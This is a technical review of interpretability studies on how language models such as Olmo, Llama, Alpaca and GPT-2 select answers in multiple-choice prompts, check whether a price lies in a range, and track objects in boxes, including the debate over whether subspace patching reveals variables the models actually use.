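In Olmo, that layer is 24. Patching changes the answer only after it, though earlier patching may raise or lower a letter's score. The result is the same for the colours and for HellaSwag, except that layers 22 and 23 also have a small effect on HellaSwag. Llama and Qwen each have one to three key layers in the middle of the network, and these also stay largely the same across datasets.

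When projected onto the vocabulary, the largest increases for the right letter come a little later, at layers 26 and 29. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that a choice made at layer 24 takes a few more layers to appear as a higher score for a token.

Attention is responsible for nearly all of the model's preference for one letter over another. MLP outputs in the late layers raise the logits of all four letters by about the same amount, while attention at layers 26, 27 and 29 widens the gap between the right letter's logit and the others. Attention has half as many parameters per layer as the MLPs, about 67 million against 135 million, but only attention can move information from the options to the last token. The roles are less separate in Chinchilla, where MLPs also helped to choose the letter.

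In each of the layers that matter, only one to four of the 32 heads add noticeably to the score of any answer letter, and some of them favour particular letters, as Chinchilla's single letter heads do. One head accounts for the effect of patching attention at layer 24. These experiments measure how much that head matters but not what it attends to, so they don't show whether it resembles Chinchilla's correct letter heads, which attend to the label, or its content gatherers, which attend to the text of the option.

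The effect of the last layers also depends on the prompt. With three solved examples before the question, they give the chosen letter nearly all of the probability. Without examples, Olmo is about as accurate but spreads its probability more widely. The examples seem to affect how much probability the model puts on answering with a letter more than which letter it chooses.

### Unusual labels

Lieberum and colleagues found that the three directions used by Chinchilla's correct letter heads worked only partly when the labels were the random letters O, E, B and P. Wiegreffe and colleagues tried these labels and also Q, Z, R and X. In the middle layers of Olmo and Qwen, projection gives noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, although these labels appear nowhere in the prompt. The models then switch abruptly to the labels they were given, Olmo at layer 29 and Qwen at layer 23.

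Patching gives the same timing. When the patched stream comes from a prompt with random letters as labels, Olmo's answer changes decisively to the new label only from layer 29, five layers later than with ordinary labels. Wiegreffe and colleagues propose that some models answer such prompts first with the label they normally expect and then with the one in the prompt. This might explain why some models do badly with unfamiliar formats.

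A footnote in the paper suggests, more generally, that layer 24 of Olmo encodes the position of the right answer and layer 29 encodes the label at that position. Suppose the right answer is the second option in two prompts, one with options labelled by letters and the other by numbers. Patching between them should turn "2" into "B" or the reverse, but this too works only from layer 29. If layer 24 already encoded a particular token, patching there should have been enough.

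That fits part of the Chinchilla result. If a model first represents "second option" and retrieves the label separately, at least some of the components involved should still work when the labels change. But purely positional information would not make the letters A to D appear in the middle layers when the prompt doesn't contain them, so the model must also store some information tied to those letters, as Chinchilla seemed to.

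The findings agree less closely for number labels. Chinchilla does badly with the labels 1 to 4, and its correct letter heads barely attend to them, whereas Olmo doesn't take the detour through A to D when the labels are numbers. Lieberum and colleagues examined how particular heads match queries to keys, while Wiegreffe and colleagues examined what the residual stream contains at the last token. A late correction of the label is compatible with weaker matching in the heads, but nobody has shown that one causes the other.

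### How the ability appears in training

Olmo's developers saved copies of the 7B base model throughout training, and Wiegreffe and colleagues tested these copies on the colour task. Accuracy rose from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, about 12 to 15% of the way through a run of roughly 652,000 steps. Some copies that could do the colour task still did poorly on the harder benchmarks, so the model learned the multiple-choice format well before it learned to answer many of the harder questions.

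In the copies that do badly, the four answer letters have almost the same logits at every layer. By 100,000 training steps, the right letter usually has the highest logit of the four, but only by a small margin. This is enough for high accuracy when only the four letters are compared. The margin keeps growing long after accuracy levels off, until the model puts most of its probability on one letter.

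A narrow lead can also mean that the model is unsure of the content. The fully trained base model separates the letters clearly on the colours, but on datasets that are difficult for it, the gap is smaller and more variable even when it answers correctly. The final logits on MMLU are therefore not enough to tell whether a model hasn't learned the format or has learned it but is having difficulty with the question.

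### Which heads make the choice

Later studies agree that a few heads in the middle layers select the answer and that the model selects an option before it selects a label. Unlike in the best-known part of the Chinchilla account, the heads with the largest effects attend mainly to the end of an option's text rather than to its letter.

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, looked for heads whose queries and keys alone give the right answer. For each option, they calculated

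score = query at the last token · key at the line break after the option,

leaving out the adjustment that models like Llama make for the distance between tokens. The head's answer is the option with the highest score. In Llama 3.1 8B, four heads in layers 16 to 18 chose well on all four benchmarks tested, and they attend strongly to the line break after the right option. Tulchinskii and colleagues call them select-and-copy heads and found similar ones in models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, although in some models the label itself may play the part of the line break.

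One such head can score higher than the model that contains it. Without solved examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 59.1% on MMLU and 39.2% on HellaSwag, while its best head scored 62.5% and 64.0%. The head was chosen using a separate 5% of the questions, and "None of the above" and "I don't know" were added to the options. The HellaSwag gap suggests that the model often selects the right option internally but fails to output its letter. Adding solved examples to the prompt narrows the gap between head and model. In Llama 3 70B, the best head scored slightly below the model on MMLU.

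When Tulchinskii and colleagues set the output of all these heads to zero, accuracy fell almost to chance. This is weaker evidence of sparsity than it might seem, because the set included every head that scored above chance.

Sun and colleagues provide stronger evidence for individual heads. Their 2026 study is about persuasion, but its main experiment bears on multiple choice generally. They gave each model a question once with a neutral sentence and once with a passage arguing for a wrong answer, and kept the cases where the passage persuaded it. They patched one head's output from the neutral prompt into the persuasive one. In a second test, on the BBQ benchmark, the model saw one prompt with too little information to answer and one with enough. They patched head outputs from the informative prompt into the ambiguous one and counted how often the answer changed from "cannot be determined"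 to the right option.

| Model | Head | Rise in probability of the right answer (persuasion) | Answers corrected (BBQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | L17 H24 | 47 points | 44.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | L29 H11 | 66 points | 47.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | L18 H19 | 36 points | 40.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | L24 H29 | 28 points | 6.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | L24 H31 | 36 points | 1.4% |

These effects are large for one head out of roughly a thousand. MLP layers had much smaller effects. Patching both Qwen heads together in the persuasion test raised the probability by about 80 percentage points. On BBQ, the Qwen heads pushed the model strongly towards the right option, but rarely far enough to overcome its initial preference for "cannot be determined".

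The heads seem to do little besides copying. In Llama, transferring only the attention pattern of L17 H24, with its values unchanged, produced 42 of the 47 points. The line break at the end of each option already carries a code for that option, and the head copies the code from whichever line break it attends to to the last token. Sun and colleagues therefore compare these heads to Chinchilla's content gatherers, which Lieberum and colleagues had identified but hardly explained.

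They also suggest how such a head finds the right option, a question left open there. In Chinchilla's correct letter heads, the query determined the choice. In these heads, the choice can be approximated well using one number per option, carried by the key, while the query sets how sharply the head distinguishes between options. Raising that number for any option made the models choose it more often. The model thus seems to score each option as it reads the list, and the head attends to the option with the highest score.

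Experiments by Wong and colleagues on Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 8B support this. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations, to tell at the end of each option whether it was correct. They then changed the activations only along the probe's direction, so that a different option was marked as correct. This moved the logit of that option's letter toward its value on a prompt where the letter is the right answer, covering 75 to 87% of the gap in Llama and 38 to 45% in Qwen. Wong and colleagues interpret the pattern of results as a sign that the mark is partly tied to the label. But it may only mark the option as correct, since the patches that failed were those that copied a correct option's mark onto an option that was already correct.

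In another test, they separated the options from their labels by shuffling the labels and leaving the options in order. At the line break after the last option, a probe could read the position of the winning option in the middle layers, but not its new label. At the tokens just before the answer, the label became readable in late layers while the position became harder to read. This matches the order that Wiegreffe and colleagues inferred from layers 24 and 29 in Olmo, and work on the MIB benchmark (2025) also suggests that models find an option's place in the list and then look up its label. The probe results alone don't show that the model uses the early information. Patching what the probe reads at the line break after the last option hardly changed the answer, whereas patching it at the final open bracket did.

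Open models also have heads that attend to the labels. The forum post on Llama 3 found some, and *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) describes four "copy" heads in Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also takes images. Whichever set of labels the prompt uses, these four rank among the top ten heads for attending to one label over the others. The size of the preference varies with the set, much as Chinchilla's correct letter heads discriminate less sharply between unfamiliar labels. An attention pattern is limited evidence of a head's role, and Tulchinskii and colleagues found heads in Llama that attended strongly to the options but were poor at selecting the correct one. In Chinchilla, path patching connected the heads that read the options to those that read the labels. Sun and colleagues traced their heads back to earlier layers but not forward to the label,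 so the connection between the two kinds of head remains untested in the models they studied.

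## How Alpaca-7B checks whether a price lies in a range

In *Interpretability at Scale* (May 2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues first wrote down four simple procedures for solving a task. They then searched Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, for internal variables that behave like the variables in each procedure. The studies of multiple-choice questions worked in the opposite order, with researchers first finding the parts of the network that mattered and then trying to work out what those parts did.

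The review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) calls the usual order reverse engineering and the opposite order concept-based interpretability. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the opposite order "what-then-where", because the researcher specifies the algorithm before looking for where the network runs it. The explanation is easy to read because a person wrote it in advance. But the search can only confirm explanations that somebody thought of, and a powerful enough search may confirm one that the network doesn't use.

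### The task and four candidate explanations

Stanford researchers made Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA 7B to follow written instructions. The model has 32 layers, and its residual stream holds 4,096 numbers at each token position. The prompt contains an instruction to answer yes only if an item costs between, for example, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise, followed by a price. The correct answer is yes for 3.50 dollars and no for 9.50 dollars.

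All amounts lie between 0.00 and 9.99. Wu and colleagues kept the gap between the two bounds between 2.50 and 7.50 because Alpaca made too many mistakes outside those limits. Within them, it answers 85% of prompts correctly. They had trouble finding a suitable task because most reasoning problems they tried were too hard for the open models of the time. An easier question, such as whether something costs more than 2.50, takes only one comparison, so there is no intermediate variable to look for.

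The four candidate explanations are causal models that all solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's ordinary answers can't show which one it uses. Their outputs differ under an interchange intervention, which sets a variable to the value it has on another prompt.

Wu and colleagues give a pair of prompts as an example. The base prompt, whose answer the intervention may change, has the range 2.50 to 7.50 and a price of 1.50. The source prompt, which supplies the new value, has the range 3.50 to 8.50 and a price of 9.50. The correct answer to both is no.

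| Candidate | Variable taken from the source prompt | Its value there | New answer to the base prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound only | Is the price above the lower bound? | True | Yes |
| Both bounds | Is the price above the lower bound? | True | Yes |
| Mid-point | The middle of the range | 6.00 | No |
| Whole range | The range itself | 3.50 to 8.50 | No |

The both-bounds candidate has two true-or-false variables, one for each bound, and answers yes when both are true. The base price of 1.50 is below its upper bound, so the upper-bound variable is already true. When the lower-bound variable also becomes true, the answer changes to yes. The lower-bound candidate gives the same result because it also checks the upper bound, but it does so only while producing the answer and has no separate variable for that check.

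The mid-point candidate measures how far the price is from the middle of the range and answers yes if the distance is at most half the range's width. With a mid-point of 6.00, a price of 1.50 is 4.50 away, which is more than the base range's half-width of 2.50, so the answer is no. The whole-range candidate also answers no, because 1.50 is not between 3.50 and 8.50.

The correct answer to both prompts is "no", so Alpaca would still output "no" if the swap only transferred the source prompt's answer. It should output "yes" only if the swap transfers the result of the lower-bound check and leaves the result of the upper-bound check unchanged.

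### Distributed alignment search

To run this test on Alpaca, researchers need to know which of the 4,096 numbers to swap, but a variable may be spread across many of them and mixed with other information. Two months earlier, the same five researchers had introduced a method for this, distributed alignment search, in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). It learns a new set of axes in which the variable occupies its own coordinates. The method found perfect matches in small networks solving simple equality and word-meaning problems.

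For one layer and token position, the search works as follows:

1. Run the base and source prompts and record the residual stream for each.
2. Multiply both vectors by a rotation matrix R, which expresses them in new axes without losing any information.
3. Replace a chosen group of the base vector's coordinates with those of the source vector.
4. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run, and let the model finish.
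5. Compare its answer with the causal model's answer after the matching swap, and adjust R by gradient descent so that the two agree more often.

In symbols, the new vector is

h_new = R⁻¹ [ (1 − m) ∘ R h_base + m ∘ R h_source ],

where ∘ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and m is a mask with a 1 for every coordinate to swap and a 0 for every other.

In an invented example, suppose the stream held only two numbers, (1, 3) on the base prompt and (5, 3) on the source prompt, and the variable was their sum. Each number depends on both the sum and the difference, so swapping one number alone would not isolate the variable. The rotation makes the sum one coordinate and the difference the other, apart from a scaling factor. Combining the source's sum of 8 with the base's difference of 2 gives (3, 5), a vector that neither prompt produced.

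The search trains only R, which has 16.8 million entries, and leaves Alpaca's weights unchanged. It uses 20,000 examples for training and then tests the result on 1,000 new ones.

In the original method, researchers had to choose the number of coordinates in advance and repeat the search for every size they wanted to try. Wu and colleagues' "boundless" version learns the size along with the rotation. Each variable gets a block of coordinates, from a boundary b₁ to a boundary b₂, and the mask value for coordinate k is

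m_k = σ((k − b₁)/β) · σ((b₂ − k)/β),

where σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. At first β is large, so the edges of the block are blurred and gradient descent can move them. As β falls during training, the edges sharpen, and for the final test every mask value becomes exactly 0 or 1. Where the search succeeded, each variable kept 5 to 10% of the dimensions, or roughly 200 to 400 of the 4,096. Where it failed, the block shrank to nothing.

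### What the search found in Alpaca

The score for a candidate is its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which Alpaca and the causal model give the same answer. The lower-bound candidate reached 90%, the both-bounds candidate 86%, the whole-range candidate 72% and the mid-point candidate 70%. With a random rotation instead of a learned one, the lower-bound and both-bounds candidates scored about 50% and the other two about 60%.

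Alpaca's own errors limit these scores, so a score near its 85% accuracy is about as high as one could expect, though a swap can occasionally do better by correcting a mistake. The comparison rules out the mid-point and whole-range explanations fairly clearly, at least in the form tested. It doesn't show which of the lower-bound and both-bounds explanations is right, because the first is a simplified version of the second, and finding two variables at once is harder than finding one.

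Wu and colleagues searched every fifth layer, at each token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. The true-or-false variables were clearest around layer 10, a token or two after the price. Their scores then fell for several tokens and rose again at the last token in later layers. This suggests that Alpaca makes the comparisons soon after reading the price and later copies the results to the position where it produces the answer. The rejected candidates had middling scores almost everywhere.

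The search doesn't identify which attention heads or MLPs compare the digits, or which heads move the results to the end. It therefore gives an algorithm and the locations of its variables, but not a circuit in the sense used in the Chinchilla study.

### New prices, instructions and contexts

A rotation with millions of trainable entries could overfit to quirks of the training prompts, so Wu and colleagues tested the learned alignments in new settings. They trained one alignment only on the range 5.49 to 8.49 and tested it on 2.51 to 5.51. It scored 94% on the training range and 95% on the new one, about the same as Alpaca's accuracy. Starting the prompt with one of 20 irrelevant sentences, such as "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights", lowered the both-bounds score only to 83%.

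The score was also 83% when the instruction asked for "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No", but the match weakened in the last few layers at the final token. This suggests that Alpaca combines the two checks with the required answer words only near the end. Olmo similarly selects an option before selecting a label.

On prompts that Alpaca gets wrong, the both-bounds score was still 71%, in roughly the same layers and positions. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer. But the swap produces right answers where the model normally fails, so it could also be adding something the model doesn't do by itself.

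The search was also run on a LLaMA-7B with random, untrained weights, to test how much it could find where nothing had been learned. It scored up to 69%, hardly better than the 66% from always giving the most common answer. It could even find a subspace that shifted probability to the words "dog" and "give". The alignment found in this random network scored 0% on all the tests with changed prompts, and also on a second random network. The Alpaca result is clearly not an accident of this kind, but a trained network contains far more structure that a search could exploit.

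### The objection: patching can open an unused pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda argued in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (November 2023) that a subspace swap can produce the expected answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. For a swap along one direction to work, the activation along it must differ between the two prompts, and changing that activation must be able to change the output. A mixture of two unrelated directions can meet both conditions. Activation along the disconnected direction differs between prompts but has no effect on anything later in the model. Activation along the dormant direction could change the output but stays the same on normal prompts. Patching along the mixture uses the difference in the disconnected direction to activate the dormant one.

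Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that returns its input unchanged:

hidden units = (x, 0, x), output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

Only h₃ carries the signal, because the output ignores h₁ and h₂ is zero for every input. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, patching along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. h₃ still holds 1, but because the output now matches the source input, the patch appears to have found where the network stores its input.

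Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small, using the Mary and John task. They searched for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name comes first or second, once in the layer 8 MLP, which plays no significant part in the known circuit, and once in the residual stream after that layer. They measured how far each patch reduced the logit difference between the two names. A 100% reduction removes the model's preference, and a larger one reverses it.

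| Patch in GPT-2 small | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |
| Answers that the learned direction changed | 4.2% | 74.8% |

Replacing one direction within the MLP activation removes almost half of the model's preference, yet replacing the whole activation does nothing useful. An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 internal activations, which it compresses to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions can't affect its output. Much of the learned direction's effect depends on these dimensions. Makelov and colleagues found even stronger directions after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so such a direction can exist even if the MLP has learned nothing about the task. They expect to find one in nearly every MLP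 between two parts of a circuit.

They still recommend using the search method in the residual stream, where it worked well, because every component's contribution to a position has to pass through the stream. They also recommend backing it up with other experiments. Wu and colleagues did search Alpaca's residual stream, but later tokens can also attend to the digits of the price directly, so the stream just after the price is not a complete bottleneck.

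### The reply and what it leaves open

Two months later, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that these directions reflect how networks spread information across their activations, and that a good method should find them.

Their best argument uses the three-unit network. Everyone agrees that h₃ is the genuine direction there, but it too overlaps with directions that the output ignores, since raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. Removing the disconnected part of h₃, as in the test on GPT-2, means that patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. By that test, h₃ would count as spurious, although it is the one direction that carries the signal. A large drop after removing the disconnected part evidently does not prove that a direction is spurious.

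They also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. They argue that a patch that changes 4% of answers has failed to find anything, and contrast this with scores of around 85% on Alpaca. The logit measure can exaggerate small effects. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the measure shows a reduction of about 50% although the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several components usually share a signal, so three patches of that strength would change the answer even if one doesn't.

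In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues made GPT-2 XL give the wrong location for the Eiffel Tower, but they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. The reply points out that such a direction only has to learn to return the source prompt's answer, which explains little about how the model recalls facts.

The two groups agree on most of the measurements. The reply's search on GPT-2 small scored 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original figures. The groups disagree about whether a pathway that carries no signal in normal use can belong to the explanation. Makelov and colleagues admit that nobody has a settled definition of the true explanation, and that the MLP might contain two real signals that cancel each other out. They think this is unlikely because it would have to happen in very many MLPs. The reply shows that Makelov and colleagues' test is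 unreliable, but it does not adequately address the random-weights result, which is harder to describe as a discovery about the trained model.

### How much a flexible search can prove

A search limited to rotations would miss a variable that the network encodes in a curved or otherwise non-linear way. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed the search to use any reversible transformation. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, every network then matches every algorithm. In practice, their search scored 100% on the Mary and John task in language models with random weights, which can't do the task. A high score is therefore informative only if the search is limited, and they see no principled way to choose that limit.

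Alpaca's alignment used only rotations, so this proof doesn't undermine it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to undermining it by showing that even linear maps can find variables that a model doesn't use. For example, a language model that correctly matches verbs to singular and plural subjects could be given an extra neuron that records whether the subject is male or female but connects to nothing downstream. A patch along a direction halfway between this neuron and the one that controls the verb can make "the woman" take "are" and "the man" take "is". By the usual test, the model now has a variable linking gender to verb number, although it uses no such rule.

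Real models needn't have a neuron this isolated. One direction that separates the prompts and another that steers the output are enough, if the groups of prompts are far enough apart. Both directions may be active in normal use, unlike in the pathway Makelov and colleagues described. Sutter and colleagues found the gender rule in Pythia-1B, a small open model, using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates.

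They also found a more plausible variable in Llama 3.1 8B, which records whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. Swapping it changed sums by ten, as expected. But removing the two dimensions involved lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so they hardly seem necessary for addition. The model might compensate for the loss, as GPT-2 small does with its backup heads. In the same plane, the direction that separated the prompts was at right angles to the one that changed the answer. The two directions could line up for a variable that models do use, whether a verb's subject is singular or plural.

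A rotation alone could not find the carry variable, which is mildly reassuring about the Alpaca finding. But Sutter and colleagues also prove a version of their result for rotations, under stricter conditions, and the Alpaca search swapped hundreds of dimensions while theirs swapped one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) raises the related concern that a swap may put a network into a state it never reaches on real text. Some of these states are harmless, but others trigger behaviour that the network doesn't normally show.

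The robustness tests on Alpaca answer only part of this. A false variable could combine a direction that separates prices above the lower bound from prices below it with an unrelated direction that makes the model say yes. Such a variable could pass the tests with new ranges and irrelevant opening sentences. It would be less likely to pass the test that changes the answers to "True" and "False", unless its steering direction favoured affirmative answers in general. Removing the subspace would be more informative, because a model that relies on these two checks should then fail at the task. Wu and colleagues report no such experiment on Alpaca.

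## How Llama-7B tracks which object is in which box, before and after fine-tuning

LLaMA 7B was turned into Alpaca by fine-tuning, which continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples. Finding price checks in Alpaca doesn't show whether fine-tuning created them or whether LLaMA could already make them. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (February 2024), Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues asked this question about a different ability. They traced the circuit that Llama-7B uses to recall which object is in which box, then looked for the same circuit in three fine-tuned versions of the model.

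### Seven boxes and four models

A typical prompt lists seven objects with their boxes, starting with "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the". The next word should be "apple". The box labels are random letters, and each object is a single token. A model that picked one of the seven objects at random would be right 14% of the time.

Kim and Schuster designed the original task in 2023 to test whether models can follow objects as the contents of boxes change. Prakash and colleagues removed these changes, so the model only has to look up a fact stated in the prompt. They also put each object before its box. With the original wording, "Box F contains the apple", the question would repeat the start of the earlier sentence, and an induction head could copy the word that followed it.

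Llama-7B answers 66% of 500 such prompts correctly. Vicuna-7B, which was fine-tuned from it on user-shared chatbot conversations, gets 67%. Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, both fine-tuned on arithmetic problems, reach 82%. Goat's developers used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. Prakash and colleagues made FLoat by training all the weights on the same arithmetic data. Kim and Schuster had already noticed that models trained on code were better at tracking objects, but it remains unclear why training on arithmetic would help.

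### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

To find the circuit in Llama-7B, Prakash and colleagues used path patching on 300 prompts, much as in the indirect-object study. They paired each prompt with another that had different objects, labels and question, and patched activations from it along one path at a time. They scored each path as

score = (p_patched − p_normal) / p_normal,

where p is the probability of the right object. If a patch lowers that probability from 0.60 to 0.45 (invented figures), the score is −0.25. The most negative scores mark the paths that matter most.

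The search started with the attention heads that act directly on the output, then moved to the heads that feed those, and continued back to the list of boxes. This gave four groups of heads, lettered in order of discovery.

| Group | Token where the heads act | Token they mostly attend to | Heads found | Heads after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Final "the" | "apple" | 50 | 40 |
| B | Final "the" | "F" in the question | 10 | 7 |
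| C | "F" in the question | "F" in the list | 25 | 20 |
| D | "F" in the list | Nearby tokens in "The apple is in Box F" | 5 | 5 |

Information flows from group D to group A. At the "F" in the list, group D heads collect information about that part of the sentence. At the "F" in the question, group C heads attend back to the "F" in the list and copy information from it. Group B heads move this information to the final "the", where it changes the queries of the group A heads. Those heads then attend to "apple" and raise its logit.

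The model therefore copies the object's name from the object's own position. The name could instead have entered the residual stream at the "F" in the list, which comes after "apple", and moved along the same chain. Prakash and colleagues note the similarity to Chinchilla, whose correct letter heads also seem to receive a choice made earlier and use it to retrieve an item from the list.

A separate experiment supports this route. The researchers blocked all heads at one position from attending to another, first in every layer, then restored the connection layer by layer to see when accuracy recovered. Accuracy depended on the final token attending to the question's "F" in early layers and to the object in later ones. It also depended on the question's "F" attending to the earlier "F" in early layers. Blocking the final token from attending to a randomly chosen position did not reduce accuracy.

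Path patching ranks heads but gives no cut-off, so the researchers chose to start with 90. To prune this set, they tested each head after removing up to 30% of the others in its group, because similar heads can compensate for one another. They removed the ones whose absence made the tested head matter most. If also removing the tested head changed the circuit's accuracy by less than 1%, they dropped it, and 72 heads remained at the end.

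That figure counts a head once for each position where it acts. The published list contains only 67 different heads because a few appear in more than one group. L11 H23, for example, appears in groups B, C and D. According to slides from the team's conference talk, there are 55,296 possible head-position pairs, so the circuit contains about 0.13% of them.

To test the circuit, Prakash and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average and left all the MLPs running. The circuit answered 66% of prompts correctly, the same as the full model, so its faithfulness (the ratio of the two accuracies) was 1.00. Random circuits with the same number of heads at each position scored 0%.

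The circuit did less well on completeness, because removing heads lowered its accuracy more than the full model's. Without group A, the circuit's accuracy fell to 0% and the full model's to 19%. Without group B, they fell to 2% and 23%. Some heads outside the circuit evidently contribute, perhaps as backups like those in GPT-2 small.

Group D matters least. Without it, the full model still answers 58% of prompts correctly, and the circuit 46%. This may be partly because the earliest group D heads are in layer 8, and eight of the 20 group C heads are in layer 8 or earlier. Those eight can't read anything group D writes, so part of what group C picks up must come from somewhere else.

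### What the heads pass on

Group B could be passing on the object's name, the box's label, or the object's place in the list. To tell these apart, Prakash and colleagues used desiderata-based component masking, which Davies and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each desideratum is a pair of prompts and the answer the model should give if the patched heads carry one particular kind of information.

Suppose the original prompt puts the document in Box X, the pot in Box Y and the cross in Box Z, and ends with a question about Box X, so the right answer is "document". The patched activations come from an alternate prompt, which always puts the book in Box A, the cup in Box B and the computer in Box C, and ends with one of three questions.

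| Information tested | Question in the alternate prompt | Answer to the original prompt if the heads carry it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Box B contains the | cup |
| Label | Box Y contains the | pot |
| Position | Box C contains the | cross |

The position test works because the alternate prompt contains neither "cross" nor "Z". The correct answer to that prompt is its third object, "computer". Heads that carried the object's name would make the model answer "computer", and heads that carried the label would direct it to Box C, which isn't in the original prompt. If the answer changes to "cross", the heads must have carried something like "third item".

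For each group and each kind of information, gradient descent searches for the set of heads to patch. In effect, it minimises

loss = −(logit of the target answer) + 0.01 × (number of heads patched).

The second term keeps the set small. Searching over heads jointly can find heads that produce the target only in combination, which patching one head at a time would miss. Prakash and colleagues trained each mask on 1,000 examples and tested the selected heads on new examples.

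The search selected all 40 heads in group A for the object's name. It selected five of the seven heads in group B and 14 of the 20 in group C for position. Group D did not respond clearly to any of the three tests. Prakash and colleagues call the group A heads value fetchers. They call the group D heads structure readers, based only on where those heads attend.

The slides and the tables in the paper's appendix label the two middle groups C, the position detector, and B, the position transmitter. One sentence in the paper swaps these roles, but the labels in the slides and tables must be the intended ones, since C feeds B.

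The meaning of "position" here is less certain. In further tests, Prakash and colleagues patched the position heads of group B from alternate prompts with irrelevant words added at the start, or between an object and its box. The model gave the target answer 35 to 38% of the time, so the heads probably don't record a token's distance from the start of the prompt.

Adding an extra box at the start of the list lowered the rate to 25%. The target assumed that the extra box would not count, so the fifth object of eight would correspond to the fourth of seven. The drop suggests that the heads do count it. Rewording one item as "Box C contains the disk", or stating that the wheel "is not in" its box, lowered the rate to between 16 and 18%, close to chance. Prakash and colleagues speculate that the model numbers the object-box pairs from the start and also tracks how the prompt relates each object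 to its box.

Even the best of these patches produced the target answer in well under half of cases. Position is the best of the three explanations tested, but these heads may not be the only influence on which object the value fetchers attend to. Newer models also use other cues when position isn't enough.

### The same heads in the fine-tuned models

Prakash and colleagues next ran the Llama-7B circuit, unchanged, in the three fine-tuned models. They also searched for circuits from scratch in Goat and FLoat, and ran those in all four models.

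| Circuit | Llama-7B | Vicuna-7B | Goat-7B | FLoat-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 66% | 67% | 82% | 82% |
| 72 heads found in Llama-7B | 66% | 65% | 73% | 72% |
| 175 heads found in Goat-7B | 77% | 76% | 81% | 79% |
| 175 heads found in FLoat-7B | 69% | 70% | 76% | 82% |

The Llama circuit has a faithfulness of 0.97 in Vicuna, 0.89 in Goat and 0.88 in FLoat. In Goat and FLoat, the two arithmetic models, the same heads have become more accurate working with the fine-tuned MLPs, and the circuit outperforms the whole of Llama-7B.

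The heads also kept their roles after fine-tuning. When Prakash and colleagues repeated the patching tests in the fine-tuned models, group A still responded to the object test, and groups B and C to the position test. Patching group A produced the target object more often in these models than in Llama, by up to 20% in Goat.

The new searches in Goat and FLoat found the same four groups of heads, at the same positions and connected in the same way. Each model's circuit contains 54 of the 72 heads in Llama's circuit, in the same groups. Prakash and colleagues describe these larger circuits as approximate supersets of Llama's and infer that fine-tuning added components to the original circuit.

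The researchers' own choices weaken that inference. They began with 200 heads in the fine-tuned models and 90 in Llama, which accounts for some of the difference in size. The table also shows that Llama's accuracy rises from 66% to 77%, without any fine-tuning, when they ablate every head outside the Goat circuit. Many of the supposedly new heads must therefore have already been useful in the original model. Prakash and colleagues suspect that the ablation removed other heads that lower Llama's score for the correct object, as the negative name movers do for the correct name in GPT-2 small. Arithmetic training might improve accuracy partly by weakening this interference, although the study did not test that.

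Fine-tuning seems to have made the models more resistant to damage. When the researchers removed the 40 value fetchers from Llama, its accuracy fell to 19%. The arithmetic models, Goat and FLoat, still had accuracies of 41% and 51% after the removal of 68 value fetchers. They must have ways of reaching the right object that their circuits don't include.

### Patching between models

To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching. It runs two models on the same prompt, rather than one model on two prompts, and replaces a component's output in one model with the same component's output from the other. For example, they replaced the outputs of chosen heads in Llama with those of the same heads in Goat.

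The patches worked, presumably because Goat and FLoat started from Llama's weights and stayed fairly close to them. If fine-tuning had changed the directions that the heads use to represent information, Llama's later layers could not have used Goat's activations.

Patching the value fetchers alone raised Llama's accuracy to that of the fine-tuned model, and patching the position transmitters also raised it substantially. Prakash and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models pass on better information about position and that their value fetchers represent the correct object better.

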